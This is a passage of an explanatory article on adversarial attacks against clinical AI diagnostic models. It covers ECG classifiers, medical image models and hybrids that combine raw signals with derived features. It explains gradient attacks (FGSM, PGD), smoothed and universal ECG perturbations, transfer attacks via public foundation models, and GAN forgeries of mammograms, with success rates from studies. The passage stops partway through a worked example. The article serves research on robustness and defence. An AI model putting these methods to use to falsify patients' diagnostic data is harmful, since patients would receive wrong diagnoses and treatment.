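# Are adversarial attacks on clinical AI diagnostic tools a realistic threat when models read both raw signals and derived features?

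## What do clinical diagnostic models read, and what counts as an attack on them?

An adversarial attack on a clinical diagnostic model is a deliberate change to the medical data the model reads, meant to make it give a wrong answer. These models are programs that have learned from thousands or millions of past cases to recognise disease in a heart tracing, a scan or some other measurement. Many read only the raw signal, which is the measurement as the sensor recorded it. Hybrid models also read derived features, which are quantities that software computes from the signal, such as the time between heartbeats. Whether having two inputs makes a hybrid model harder to fool depends a good deal on where the features come from.

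### One tracing and what software computes from it

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, each a different view of the same activity. At 500 samples a second, this produces 60,000 voltage values, which are the raw signal. Each heartbeat appears as a small P wave when the upper chambers of the heart activate, then a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex when the main pumping chambers activate, then a broader T wave as those chambers recover.

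Doctors read ECG tracings mostly through measurements. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) lists the usual ones, including heart rate, PR interval, QRS duration, ST-segment deviation and QT interval. Conventional ECG software extracts similar features and applies fixed rules to them.

The median heart rate among the 45,878 patients in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) was 76 beats a minute. At that rate, the R-R interval, the time from one QRS spike to the next, averages about 790 milliseconds. The patients' median QRS duration was 93 milliseconds, or about 46 of the 5,000 samples in each lead. The ST level is the voltage just after the QRS complex, compared with the baseline, and a raised ST level is the classic sign of a heart attack. The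 QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so software usually corrects it for heart rate. Bazett's formula, which the study used, divides the QT interval by the square root of the R-R interval in seconds. One feature can therefore depend on another, and both depend on where the software marks the start or end of a wave.

A spectrogram, which is a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, is a very different kind of derived feature. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Approach for Atrial Fibrillation Classification from 12-Lead ECG*, Laranjeira, Pimentel and colleagues make one from a single lead to detect atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the R-R intervals become irregular. They slide a window of 512 samples (about 1.7 seconds) along the trace in steps of a quarter of its length and compute the frequencies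 inside it. They then keep the band from 0.5 to 50 hertz and shrink the result to a grey image of 80 by 320 pixels. That image has 25,600 values, while a QRS duration is one number, so an argument about derived features that holds for QRS duration may well fail for a spectrogram.

### A hybrid model for heart attacks

*Novel machine learning fusion architectures integrating electrocardiogram representations* (Ji, Riek and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a hybrid. The researchers aimed to detect two overlapping conditions using 10,393 ECGs that ambulance crews recorded from 7,397 people with chest pain in Pittsburgh, Charlotte and Chapel Hill. Acute coronary syndrome (ACS) is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, ranging from unstable angina to a heart attack. Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is the most urgent form, in which a coronary artery is blocked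 or nearly blocked and the patient needs immediate treatment.

The model has two branches. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and reads 417 handcrafted features. The other is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small learned filters over the waveform. The CNN reads the "median beat", one representative heartbeat that software computes from the ten-second recording to remove noise. Even the waveform branch therefore reads processed data, and the processing removes any variation between beats, including an irregular rhythm.

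Ji and colleagues joined the branches in four ways. In the simplest, each branch produces a probability for "disease" and one for "no disease", and a small linear model combines the four numbers. The second design uses the same four numbers,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(W p + b), \qquad p = [\,p^{RF}_0,\; p^{RF}_1,\; p^{CNN}_0,\; p^{CNN}_1\,]$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Here, though, training continues back into the CNN, so that the network adapts to what the forest contributes. The forest itself stays fixed, because the hard yes-or-no splits in its trees give this kind of training nothing to work with. The remaining two designs join the branches earlier. One places the CNN's internal summary of the beat, 512 numbers, next to the 417 features. The other blends that summary with the outputs of the individual trees, using a weight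 that the model works out afresh for each patient.

The researchers held back 741 patients for the final test. Of these, 125 had ACS, and 62 of those 125 had OMI. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly picked patient with the disease above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | ACS | OMI |
|---|---|---|
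| Random forest alone | 0.870 | 0.926 |
| CNN alone | 0.855 | 0.939 |
| Decisions combined, no retraining | 0.878 | 0.939 |
| Decisions combined, CNN retrained | 0.878 | 0.960 |
| CNN summary joined to the 417 features | 0.861 | 0.943 |
| CNN summary blended with tree outputs | 0.861 | 0.925 |

The retrained combination did best. At its chosen threshold, it detected 48 of the 62 OMI cases (77.4%), while a commercial device detected 15 (24.2%). The gain over the CNN, the better single branch, is much smaller, and their 95% intervals for OMI overlap a lot (0.901 to 0.972 for the CNN, 0.934 to 0.983 for the combination). These intervals are a safer guide than the p-values, which Ji and colleagues report as below 0.001 for most comparisons. Their test compares 1,000 random resamplings of the same 741 patients, so more resamplings would shrink the p-values without adding any patients. The test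 patients came from the same three ambulance systems as the training patients.

A better reason to combine the branches is that they make different mistakes. Flattened or inverted T waves were more common among the ACS cases that only the forest caught, while those that only the CNN caught tended to have unusually tall T waves. An attack that fools one branch might therefore not fool the other, but this helps less if the model relies mostly on one branch. The blended design relied mostly on the forest, giving it an average weight of 0.958 for OMI and 0.812 for ACS.

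### Which of these models doctors can use in 2026

Ji and colleagues' model is a research model. The closest product is probably EchoNext, which looks for structural heart disease (faults in the valves, walls or chambers) and suggests who should have a heart ultrasound. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared it on 8 June. Physicians can access it through the online service OpenEvidence, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*.

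It is unclear whether the cleared version of EchoNext is a hybrid in the sense used here. Its developers have also released a research model with the same architecture, EchoNext-Mini, which reads the waveform plus seven separate fields: sex, age, ventricular rate, atrial rate, PR interval, QRS duration and corrected QT interval. The product's clearance summary mentions only the waveform and "basic demographic inputs". The developers may have dropped the rates and intervals, or just not listed them.

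Other recent products look more like waveform readers. Hodson (2026) reports in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* that Tempus ECG-PH, which the FDA cleared in August 2026 to detect signs of high pressure in the lung arteries, analyses only ECG data. Innolitics' *ECG-AI Cardiac Amyloidosis (CA) 12-Lead Algorithm (1040)* lists the 12-lead digital waveform as the input to an algorithm that detects cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced FDA authorisation for Queen of Hearts, an ECG model for acute heart attacks. Of these products, its purpose is closest to that of Ji and colleagues' work.

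A product whose only input is an ECG may still use both the raw signal and derived features, because its software can compute the features itself. Manufacturers can buy software for this step. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*, describes a newly cleared library that device makers can build into their equipment to find QRS complexes, extract their features and measure heart rate.

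### Three arrangements that look alike

Write $x$ for the raw signal and $f$ for the diagnostic model. A second input can then come from three places.

- Arrangement A: the model's own software computes the features from the signal it receives. If $g$ is the feature computation, the model's output is $f(x, g(x))$.
- Arrangement B: the recording device, or the hospital system behind it, computes the features and sends them as separate fields $z$. The output is $f(x, z)$.
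- Arrangement C: the extra input $u$ is an independent measurement, such as a blood test or a second sensor. The output is $f(x, u)$.

Suppose an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the signal after it is recorded but before it reaches the model. Under arrangement A, the model computes $f(x+\delta, g(x+\delta))$. The features are computed from the altered signal, so the two inputs always agree. Under arrangement B, the model computes $f(x+\delta, z)$, where $z$ still describes the original tracing unless the attacker also edits those fields. If the attacker alters the signal before the device makes its measurements, $z$ reflects the altered signal, as in arrangement A. Under arrangement C, the blood test result stays the same because it does not depend on the voltage trace.

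Ji and colleagues' model belongs to arrangement A, because both branches start from the same ten seconds of ECG. So does Laranjeira and colleagues' detector, which turns one lead into an image, a time series and a spectrogram and gives each to its own network. Oladunni and Aneni (2025), in *Explainable Deep Neural Network for Multimodal ECG Signals*, do much the same with the trace, its frequency spectrum and a time-frequency picture. In each of these last two models, the three inputs come from the same ECG signal, although both papers call their models "multimodal", which suggests several sources of evidence about the patient. Oladunni and Aneni's accuracy was highest, at 97%, when they joined the networks' internal features, while Ji and colleagues did best by joining final decisions, so there is no settled way to build these models.

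EchoNext-Mini is an example of arrangement B. According to the data archive PhysioNet, the model's developers took the heart rate and intervals from files in GE MUSE, a commercial system that stores these values alongside the ECG waveform. When Otabor and colleagues tried the model on another hospital's data, they had to compute the intervals themselves from machine-marked start and end points of each wave. The model did not change, but part of the feature computation moved from the hospital's system to the people running the model. That moved the setup from arrangement B towards A, so the label describes an installation more than a model.

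In the same study, the second hospital's data had no atrial rate, so Otabor and colleagues followed the developers' rule for missing values and entered zero for every patient. They also entered zero for the PR interval in the 15.3% of patients in whom it could not be measured. The model still reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.820 on its developers' test data. It therefore accepts an atrial rate of zero alongside the tracing of a beating heart and still produces a score, so catching an attacker through mismatched inputs would require a separate check that the fields agree with the signal.

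The HEART score is the everyday example of arrangement C. Emergency doctors use it for chest pain, and it combines the patient's history, ECG, age and risk factors with troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle leaks into the blood. Al-Zaiti, Besomi and colleagues (2020) compared their ECG model with it in *Machine learning-based prediction of acute coronary syndrome*. The additional data can also come from a second sensor. Medical Device Network describes cleared software from Eko that analyses heart sounds from a smart stethoscope, together with an ECG when there is one. The age and sex fields in EchoNext-Mini also lie outside the trace, but they carry far less information about the heart's current state than a troponin test does.

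### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or chosen to make a model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to heart tracings, after Finlayson and colleagues had warned about attacks on medical models in general. It adds two conditions for the usual case, which are that the correct diagnosis must stay the same and the altered input must still look real. A loose electrode that confuses the model is not an attack, because it is an accident. Swapping in another patient's tracing is fraud, but it is not necessarily an adversarial example, since the model may well have read that tracing correctly.

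Researchers usually define "still looks real" with a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make, for example 0.01 millivolts at any point of the trace. The budget only roughly approximates what a cardiologist would notice. For arrangement B, it also needs a second part, because a limit in millivolts doesn't restrict how far someone may edit a QRS duration.

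The two standard recipes rely on the gradient. A neural network learns by lowering its loss, a number that grows as its answer moves away from the correct one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each voltage value, the direction in which a nudge would raise the loss, and how steeply. Training uses gradients to change the network. An attacker leaves the network alone and changes the tracing. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does it in one step:

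$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original tracing, $y$ the correct diagnosis, $f$ the network, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the tracing. The sign function keeps only plus or minus, so every voltage value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. This is the best single step if the loss is roughly linear nearby. Changing each point $i$ by $\delta_i$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i \,\partial L/\partial x_i$, and if no $\delta_i$ can exceed $\epsilon$ in size, that total is at most $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial L/\partial x_i|$. On a standard ECG this last sum has 60,000 terms, none of them negative, so changes too small to see can add up to a different diagnosis.

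The loss is not really linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x'_t = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x'_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x'_{t-1}), y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x'_0 = x$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $x'_t$ is the tracing after step $t$. Clip keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Han and colleagues started their own attack with 20 of these steps, using $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10$ in the units of the input. A value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ten steps, and the later steps let the other values adjust.

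As written, both formulas push the network away from the right answer but not toward any particular wrong one. An attacker who wants a specific wrong diagnosis replaces $y$ with that diagnosis and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Han and colleagues tried to make the network classify tracings with atrial fibrillation as "normal", a mistake that could leave a patient at higher risk of a stroke.

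FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker needs the model's internal parameters to compute the gradient. They also need a gradient to exist, so neither applies directly to the random forest in Ji and colleagues' model. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and may only be able to submit tracings and observe the outputs. A transfer attack avoids the need for the target's parameters by computing the adversarial example on a model the attacker does have, in the hope that the target makes the same mistake. The public weights of EchoNext-Mini would be an obvious starting point for attacking the commercial EchoNext, although a shared architecture doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. All of these attacks alter the input to a trained model, whereas data poisoning corrupts the training examples, so that the model itself is faulty.

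## How easily can a model that reads only the raw signal or image be fooled?

An attacker who has a copy of the model and can edit its input can change most diagnoses with alterations that doctors often miss. Researchers showed this for medical images in 2018 and for ECGs in 2019. Without a copy, the results range from complete failure of the model to almost no effect, depending largely on how closely the model the attacker practices on resembles the target.

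### Hiding a change in a heart tracing

Later ECG attacks build on a 2019 experiment by Han and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020. The researchers attacked a 13-layer neural network that had won a 2017 contest for detecting atrial fibrillation from single-lead ECGs, the kind a smartwatch records. The network reads only the voltage trace and classifies it as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. They trained it on 90% of the contest's 8,528 public recordings, and it classified about 88% of the rest correctly.

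Ordinary PGD leaves visible marks on an ECG. After 20 steps, many voltage values have moved up or down by the maximum amount allowed. The change is flat where neighbouring values moved the same way, and jumps from one limit to the other within 1/300 of a second where they moved in opposite directions. The result looks like a small square wave, which no heart produces. The same pattern would be much harder to see in a scan. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this by plotting the same two sets of numbers as grey images, which look nearly alike, and as line curves, where the differences stand out.

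Han and colleagues' solution was to smooth the change while computing it. They let the attack adjust a hidden sequence $\theta$, blurred it in five different ways, and added only the average of the five, $\delta$, to the tracing:

$$\delta = \frac{B_5\theta + B_7\theta + B_{11}\theta + B_{15}\theta + B_{19}\theta}{5}$$

$B_n$ replaces each value with a weighted average of $n$ neighbouring samples, with the nearest weighted most. At 300 samples a second, the widest blur covers about 63 milliseconds. The weights add up to one, so no voltage value can move further than the largest value in $\theta$, and the change stays within the original budget.

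Blurring a finished PGD change would average away many of the ups and downs that made it work. Running PGD on $\theta$ avoids this because every step raises the loss computed after blurring. The researchers started from an ordinary PGD result and ran another 40 steps on $\theta$.

The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test tracings it had classified correctly. Two specialists then compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class, so the alterations rarely changed the diagnosis a doctor would make.

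The specialists also tried to pick out the altered tracing in each pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth version (65% for the heart-rhythm specialist and 59% for the other). Smoothing therefore made the changes hard to spot but not quite invisible, at least to someone who knows that one of the two tracings is false, whereas a doctor on a ward has no such warning and no original to compare.

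When Han and colleagues added random noise to these altered tracings and smoothed the result, they could still produce misclassified tracings in 87.6% of cases. Such tracings are therefore not rare, and an attacker doesn't need to get every voltage value exactly right.

Chen and colleagues attacked a different network trained on the same contest data, and aimed for a specific wrong diagnosis each time. They measured smoothness as the variance of the difference between neighbouring points of the perturbation $\delta$:

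$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

Chen and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero to shifting the whole trace up by a constant, since that doesn't change its shape, and a high score to a jagged change. Using this measure, their white-box attack succeeded in at least 99.7% of cases for every combination of true and false diagnosis. That isn't directly comparable with Han and colleagues' 74%, because Chen and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of the change and instead looked for the smoothest one that worked.

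Three cardiologists classified 12 original tracings and 36 altered versions, and all three gave every altered tracing the same diagnosis as its original. They apparently took the small changes for instrument noise and based their diagnoses on the spacing between the peaks, which the attack had left mostly unchanged.

Both experiments used single-lead recordings. Jia and Liao (2025, *CPR*) ran the smooth attack on the standard 12-lead ECG, against a network trained on PTB-XL, a large public dataset. The network's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.69, a serious drop but not a collapse. The paper is short and gives the wrong title for the work that introduced the smooth attack, so its numbers deserve some caution.

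### One pattern for every patient

All these attacks except the random-noise variations start from the recording itself, so the attacker needs the recording first and then some time to work on it. A universal perturbation removes that step. It is one fixed pattern $v$ that the attacker computes in advance and adds to anyone's recording, chosen to raise the loss on average over many patients:

$$\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+v), y)\big]$$

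In *SCAR* (December 2025), the same two researchers, Jia and Liao, report that a universal pattern fails if it has to stay within the usual 0.01 millivolts, because heartbeats differ too much from person to person. They therefore allowed changes of up to 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead (V1), and up to 0.2 millivolts in the other chest leads (V2 to V6). To keep the pattern looking like something a heart could produce, they restricted it to frequencies below 15 hertz and smoothed it over about 50 milliseconds, applying these filters at every step of the search. For comparison, they computed another universal pattern with an older method and filtered it only at the end.

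| Target | Filtered at the end | Filtered at every step |
|---|---|---|
| The network used to compute the pattern | 80% | 82% |
| A different network (ResNet) | 17% | 58% |
| A network combining convolution with a transformer | 35% | 31% |
| CNN, CPSC2018 recordings | 25% | 29% |
| CNN, Chapman-Shaoxing recordings | 31% | 35% |

Filtering at every step made a big difference only for the ResNet. For the network with a transformer, the older method did slightly better. On the two other collections of recordings, the new pattern changed about one diagnosis in three. Jia and Liao report no test with a random smooth pattern of the same size, so it is hard to say how many of these changes come from the careful design. A 0.2-millivolt disturbance of any shape might change some diagnoses.

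Jia and Liao's successful attacks made the network diagnose a heart attack 90% of the time, although they didn't aim for any particular wrong diagnosis. They explain that a slow, smooth bump after the QRS complex looks like a raised ST level, so this was the easiest mistake to cause within their limits. Doctors usually treat a new ST rise of 0.1 millivolts in two neighbouring leads as a sign of a heart attack, but the cut-offs for V2 and V3 are between 0.15 and 0.25 millivolts. The pattern is therefore large enough to create the sign by itself.

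### Adversarial example or forged record?

If a cardiologist would also read the altered tracing as a heart attack, the alteration is closer to swapping in another patient's tracing than to an adversarial example, because the model has read a forged record correctly. The output is still wrong about the patient, so the attacker gets the same result. Improving the model could help it resist adversarial examples, but would not let it detect a perfect forgery from the tracing alone.

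Jia and Liao call their method "semantic" forgery and say the change is visible. They report that cardiologists found changes of this size consistent with real disease, but don't give the number of cardiologists or tracings.

There are two reasons to doubt that the forgery is convincing. A convincing imitation of a heart attack should fool most competent networks, yet the network with a transformer changed its answer only 31% of the time on the same collection of recordings. The pattern is also fixed in time, while each patient's heartbeats fall at different moments. Jia and Liao describe no step that aligns the pattern with the heartbeats, so a bump that follows the QRS complex in one patient may land in the middle of it in another. The method is probably best seen as a large adversarial perturbation that sometimes amounts to a forgery. Jia and Liao also mention a stricter version, limited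 to 5 hertz, that is indistinguishable from the original by eye, but they give no success rate for it.

A much clearer example of forgery comes from *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), which added signs of cancer to normal mammograms and removed them from mammograms that showed cancer. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images, a second learns to detect the alterations, and each improves by competing with the other. The diagnostic model under attack was trained on mammograms from one medical centre. It had classified 363 test images correctly, but the altered versions of 251 of them (69%) fooled it. Removing signs of cancer worked far more often (42 of 44 images) than adding them (209 of 319).

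The model separated forged cancers from forged normal images better (AUROC 0.94) than it separated the real ones (0.82). One likely reason is that the researchers built the GAN's second network from the diagnostic model itself. The attack therefore used inside knowledge of the model, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a similar GAN on other mammograms.

Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to tell real images from forged ones in a mixed set, without having to diagnose them. Afterwards they studied 100 real images beside their forged versions and tried again with new images.

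| Reader's experience | Real images recognised | Forgeries caught | Real, after training | Forgeries, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 94% | 29% | 85% | 30% |
| 13 years | 65% | 51% | 49% | 65% |
| 12 years | 100% | 35% | 97% | 51% |
| 7 years | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| Under 1 year | 61% | 44% | 65% | 27% |

The study's headline range of 29% to 71% of forgeries caught is a bit misleading without the results for real images. If a reader guesses, the percentage of forgeries caught and the percentage of real images correctly identified will add up to about 100, and the least experienced reader's 61% and 44% come close to that. By this measure, training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years of experience. The second reader caught more forgeries after training mainly because she had become more suspicious of all the images, and she wrongly suspected half of the real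 ones.

The images had less than half the width and height of the largest originals, because GANs become unstable at high resolution. Two readers also saw smaller versions and generally did better on those, so more detail didn't make the forgeries easier to catch. Image generators have improved greatly since 2021, so readers would probably find a repeat of this study harder today.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

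The first widely cited tests on medical images used much smaller changes. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The models were 91%, 95% and 88% accurate on unaltered images. White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of all three to 0% with changes the researchers could not see.

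In the black-box version, Finlayson and colleagues computed the changes on a second model and transferred them to the target. Accuracy fell to almost zero for eye images, 15% for X-rays and 38% for skin. They also tried visible patches, which work on any image without a separate calculation for each patient. Transferred patches left accuracy below 10% on all three tasks. Patches cut from ordinary medical images left it between 68% and 92%, so the damage came from the patch's design and not just from covering part of the image.

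The attacker in this "black-box" test still had an advantage, because the second model had the same architecture as the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, tested an attacker who knew less. This attacker couldn't see the target's parameters or submit images to it, and had to work entirely on a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the target. They split the training images into two halves so that the surrogate could be trained on different patients' images than the target, and they used two architectures.

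The scores below are the target's AUROC after the attack, so a lower score means a more successful attack. A score below 0.5 means the model ranks healthy images above diseased ones more often than not.

| Surrogate compared with target | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
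| Same architecture, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Both different | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Both different, half as many images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With eye photographs, an attacker who used a different architecture from the target model's and a smaller set of other patients' images reduced the model's performance only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.80. The attacker's images came from the same source as the model's, so a real outsider with images from another hospital and camera might reduce it even less.

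All of these models started from random parameters. Many medical models are instead adapted from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When the target and surrogate both started this way and shared an architecture and training images, the AUROC for eye photographs fell from 0.94 to 0.00. With different architectures, it still fell to 0.24. Sharing a starting point seems to give the two models similar weaknesses.

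A hospital that keeps its training data private may still be exposed if its model starts from a public pre-trained network. Bortsova and colleagues trained target models on a small set of images and surrogate models on a larger, separate set. For eye photographs, attacks lowered the pre-trained target's score from 0.88 to 0.45 even when the surrogate had a different architecture. The attacks did little harm on chest X-rays (0.69 to 0.62) or tissue images (0.79 to 0.75), where pre-training had also improved the models less or not at all.

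### Tests on current models

That finding matters more now because developers increasingly build on foundation models, large networks already trained on huge numbers of medical images that anyone can adapt to a particular task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven public models that read tissue images. For each, they trained a simple classifier to sort small patches of tissue into nine types. They then computed a single noise pattern on one model, UNI2-h, from 900 patches, which took about 13 minutes on a desktop computer.

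Adding the pattern to new patches cut UNI2-h's accuracy to 12%, about what guessing would give. The same pattern also worked on models that weren't used to compute it, lowering Virchow2's accuracy from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96% to 49%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. On a different collection of tissue images, accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the attack transferred much less well to new data than to new models.

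The pattern could change each pixel by up to 20 of 255 brightness levels, or about 8%, whereas Bortsova and colleagues had allowed about 1%. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but don't report testing this with pathologists. They also suggest the attack threatens FDA-regulated products. That is plausible for a product built on one of these models, but they didn't test any product, and a diagnosis usually combines many patches from a slide.

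*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) applies the same idea to a raw signal, the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The attacker uses a public EEG encoder, a network that turns the signal into features, to compute a change to the signal. The attacker then uses that change against private models built on the same encoder, without querying them. In the paper's examples, the altered and original traces almost completely overlap at normal scale, and the differences become clear only at eight times magnification. This attack is probably the closest parallel to one on an ECG product that uses a public foundation model.

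Recent models mostly do as badly under white-box attacks as models did in 2018. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), classifiers with ordinary training scored 0% on five sets of small medical images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Versions trained to resist such attacks scored 57% to 74%. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) covers vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. After ordinary fine-tuning for medical use, their accuracy under PGD was about 25%.

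Not every model is so easily fooled, however. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes white-box attacks on a model that detects faint objects in CT scans, and even the optimization-based attack succeeded only about half the time. That model helps to choose scanner settings, using scans of a test object, so the result is weak evidence about diagnostic models.

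Some reported success rates need careful interpretation. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, 2026) report that about 81% of transferred attacks on medical images succeeded for most methods they tried. But they used networks trained on everyday photographs and never adapted them to medical tasks. They also counted any wrong answer after an attack as a success, so the figure may include many images the networks would have got wrong anyway.

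### What the tests take for granted

Most of these experiments assume conditions that favor the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray models. Only five considered an attacker with less than full knowledge of the model, and all 16 used a single dataset. The reviewers consider access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic. In their own tests, the results varied considerably with the dataset and architecture, and some models resisted the attacks.

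Attackers don't need the model's parameters if they use a transfer attack, or the patient's recording in advance if they use a universal pattern. But in nearly every test, they can still change the digital input directly. The researchers alter a stored file and pass it straight to the network, without the filtering, compression or resizing that a hospital's systems might apply. A real attacker would have to alter the data between the sensor and the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cardiologist with access to the patient's files could do this, as could a hacker who intercepts an upload from a wearable monitor.

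Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who injects an electrical signal while the device is recording, without touching the file. The attacker wouldn't know exactly when the recording starts, and the device would filter out some frequencies, so they shifted each pattern randomly in time and filtered it before adding it to other people's ECGs. Patterns that covered the full 30 seconds still produced the chosen wrong diagnosis in more than 97% of cases, but shorter ones usually did so far less often. They tested this only on stored recordings because they had no equipment for injecting a real signal.

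## Does adding derived features make an attack harder in principle?

Derived features can make a small attack harder, because some of them barely change when the voltages do. An attack is still possible if the model's software computes the features from the same signal, since anyone who alters the signal alters the features too. How much the features help depends largely on how heavily the model relies on them compared with the raw signal, and ordinary training optimizes that balance only for accuracy.

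### The case for coarse measurements

Han and colleagues proposed derived features as a defense when they discussed their 2019 attack. They argued that small changes are less likely to fool people, who classify ECGs by coarse features such as the R-R interval and the shape of the P wave. These features change less when someone alters the voltages slightly, and they often have a biological meaning. Han and colleagues therefore suggested, but did not test, combining known ECG markers with deep learning, which might make models both more accurate and more robust.

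Simple arithmetic suggests that some derived features do make an attack harder. Attacks such as FGSM rely on the combined effect of tiny changes to thousands of voltages, which Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, call the "accumulation effect". But moving every input to an average by $\epsilon$ moves the average by only $\epsilon$, whether it has 20 inputs or 20,000.

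But a model given a robust feature won't necessarily rely on it. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) explains that training rewards only accuracy, so a network has no reason to prefer the features people use over patterns that are easy to disturb. *ECGGuard* (2026), a paper on hiding watermarks in ECGs, also warns that deep classifiers often rely on different features from those cardiologists look at first.

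Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this can happen even in a very simple case. Their imaginary data have two classes, +1 and −1. One coarse feature equals the correct class 95% of the time, and many fine features are each very weakly related to it. With 10,000 fine features, for example, each could have a mean shifted 0.04 toward the correct class and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all 10,000 reduces that standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average almost always matches the class.

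An attacker who changes every feature by 0.08 can push that average from 0.04 on the correct side to 0.04 on the wrong side, but this hardly affects the coarse feature. A standard linear classifier trained on all the features scores above 99% on unaltered data and below 1% under attack, while one that used only the coarse feature would score 95% on both.

In this example, the model becomes robust by ignoring the fine features, and having the coarse one available is not enough. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues got a robust classifier of handwritten digits from ordinary training by giving it only the features most closely related to the answer. As they added weaker features, accuracy rose and robustness fell. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) traces the whole conflict between accuracy and robustness, in the models it analyses,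 to features that are useful but easy to alter. A hybrid model keeps those features because it still reads the raw signal.

How much a hybrid model relies on derived features depends partly on its design. The random forest in Ji and colleagues' heart-attack model has to use its 417 handcrafted features because they are its only input. But the layer that combines the forest's output with the neural network's was trained for accuracy on ordinary ECGs, so it could still give the network more weight.

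Jia and Liao ran a related test in *CPR*, their study of the smooth attack on 12-lead ECGs. They restricted a network to the parts of the trace that contain the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. Under attack, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.533, compared with 0.532 without the restriction. The restriction blocks changes between the waves, but an attacker can still alter all the voltages inside them. Their complete method scored 0.632, but it also trained the network to produce the same internal summary for an attacked trace as for the original, so knowledge of the heart may not explain the improvement.

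### Two inputs from one signal

Under arrangement A, the argument against Han and colleagues' proposal takes one line. Since the features $g(x)$ come from the signal $x$, the whole model

$$h(x) = f(x, g(x))$$

depends on $x$ alone. To an attacker, the hybrid is just a longer model with some hand-written steps in the middle, and there is no second input to break into.

This argument correctly shows that an attacker needs access only to the signal, but it doesn't show that a small change to the signal is enough to change a model's answer, which is the issue Han and colleagues' proposal addresses. For example, a program that answers "normal" to every ECG is also a function of $x$ alone, yet no change to the signal can alter its answer.

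### A worked example

Suppose a hybrid model adds a score from a raw branch to a score from a derived branch, and gives the right diagnosis as long as the total favours it. The numbers here are invented. The raw branch reads 1,000 voltage samples and gives each one a weight of 0.5 per millivolt, positive or negative. The derived branch reads the ST level, taken as the mean of 20 of those samples, and gives it a weight of 20 per millivolt. For this patient, each branch favours the right diagnosis by 3, so the attacker has to overcome a total of 6.

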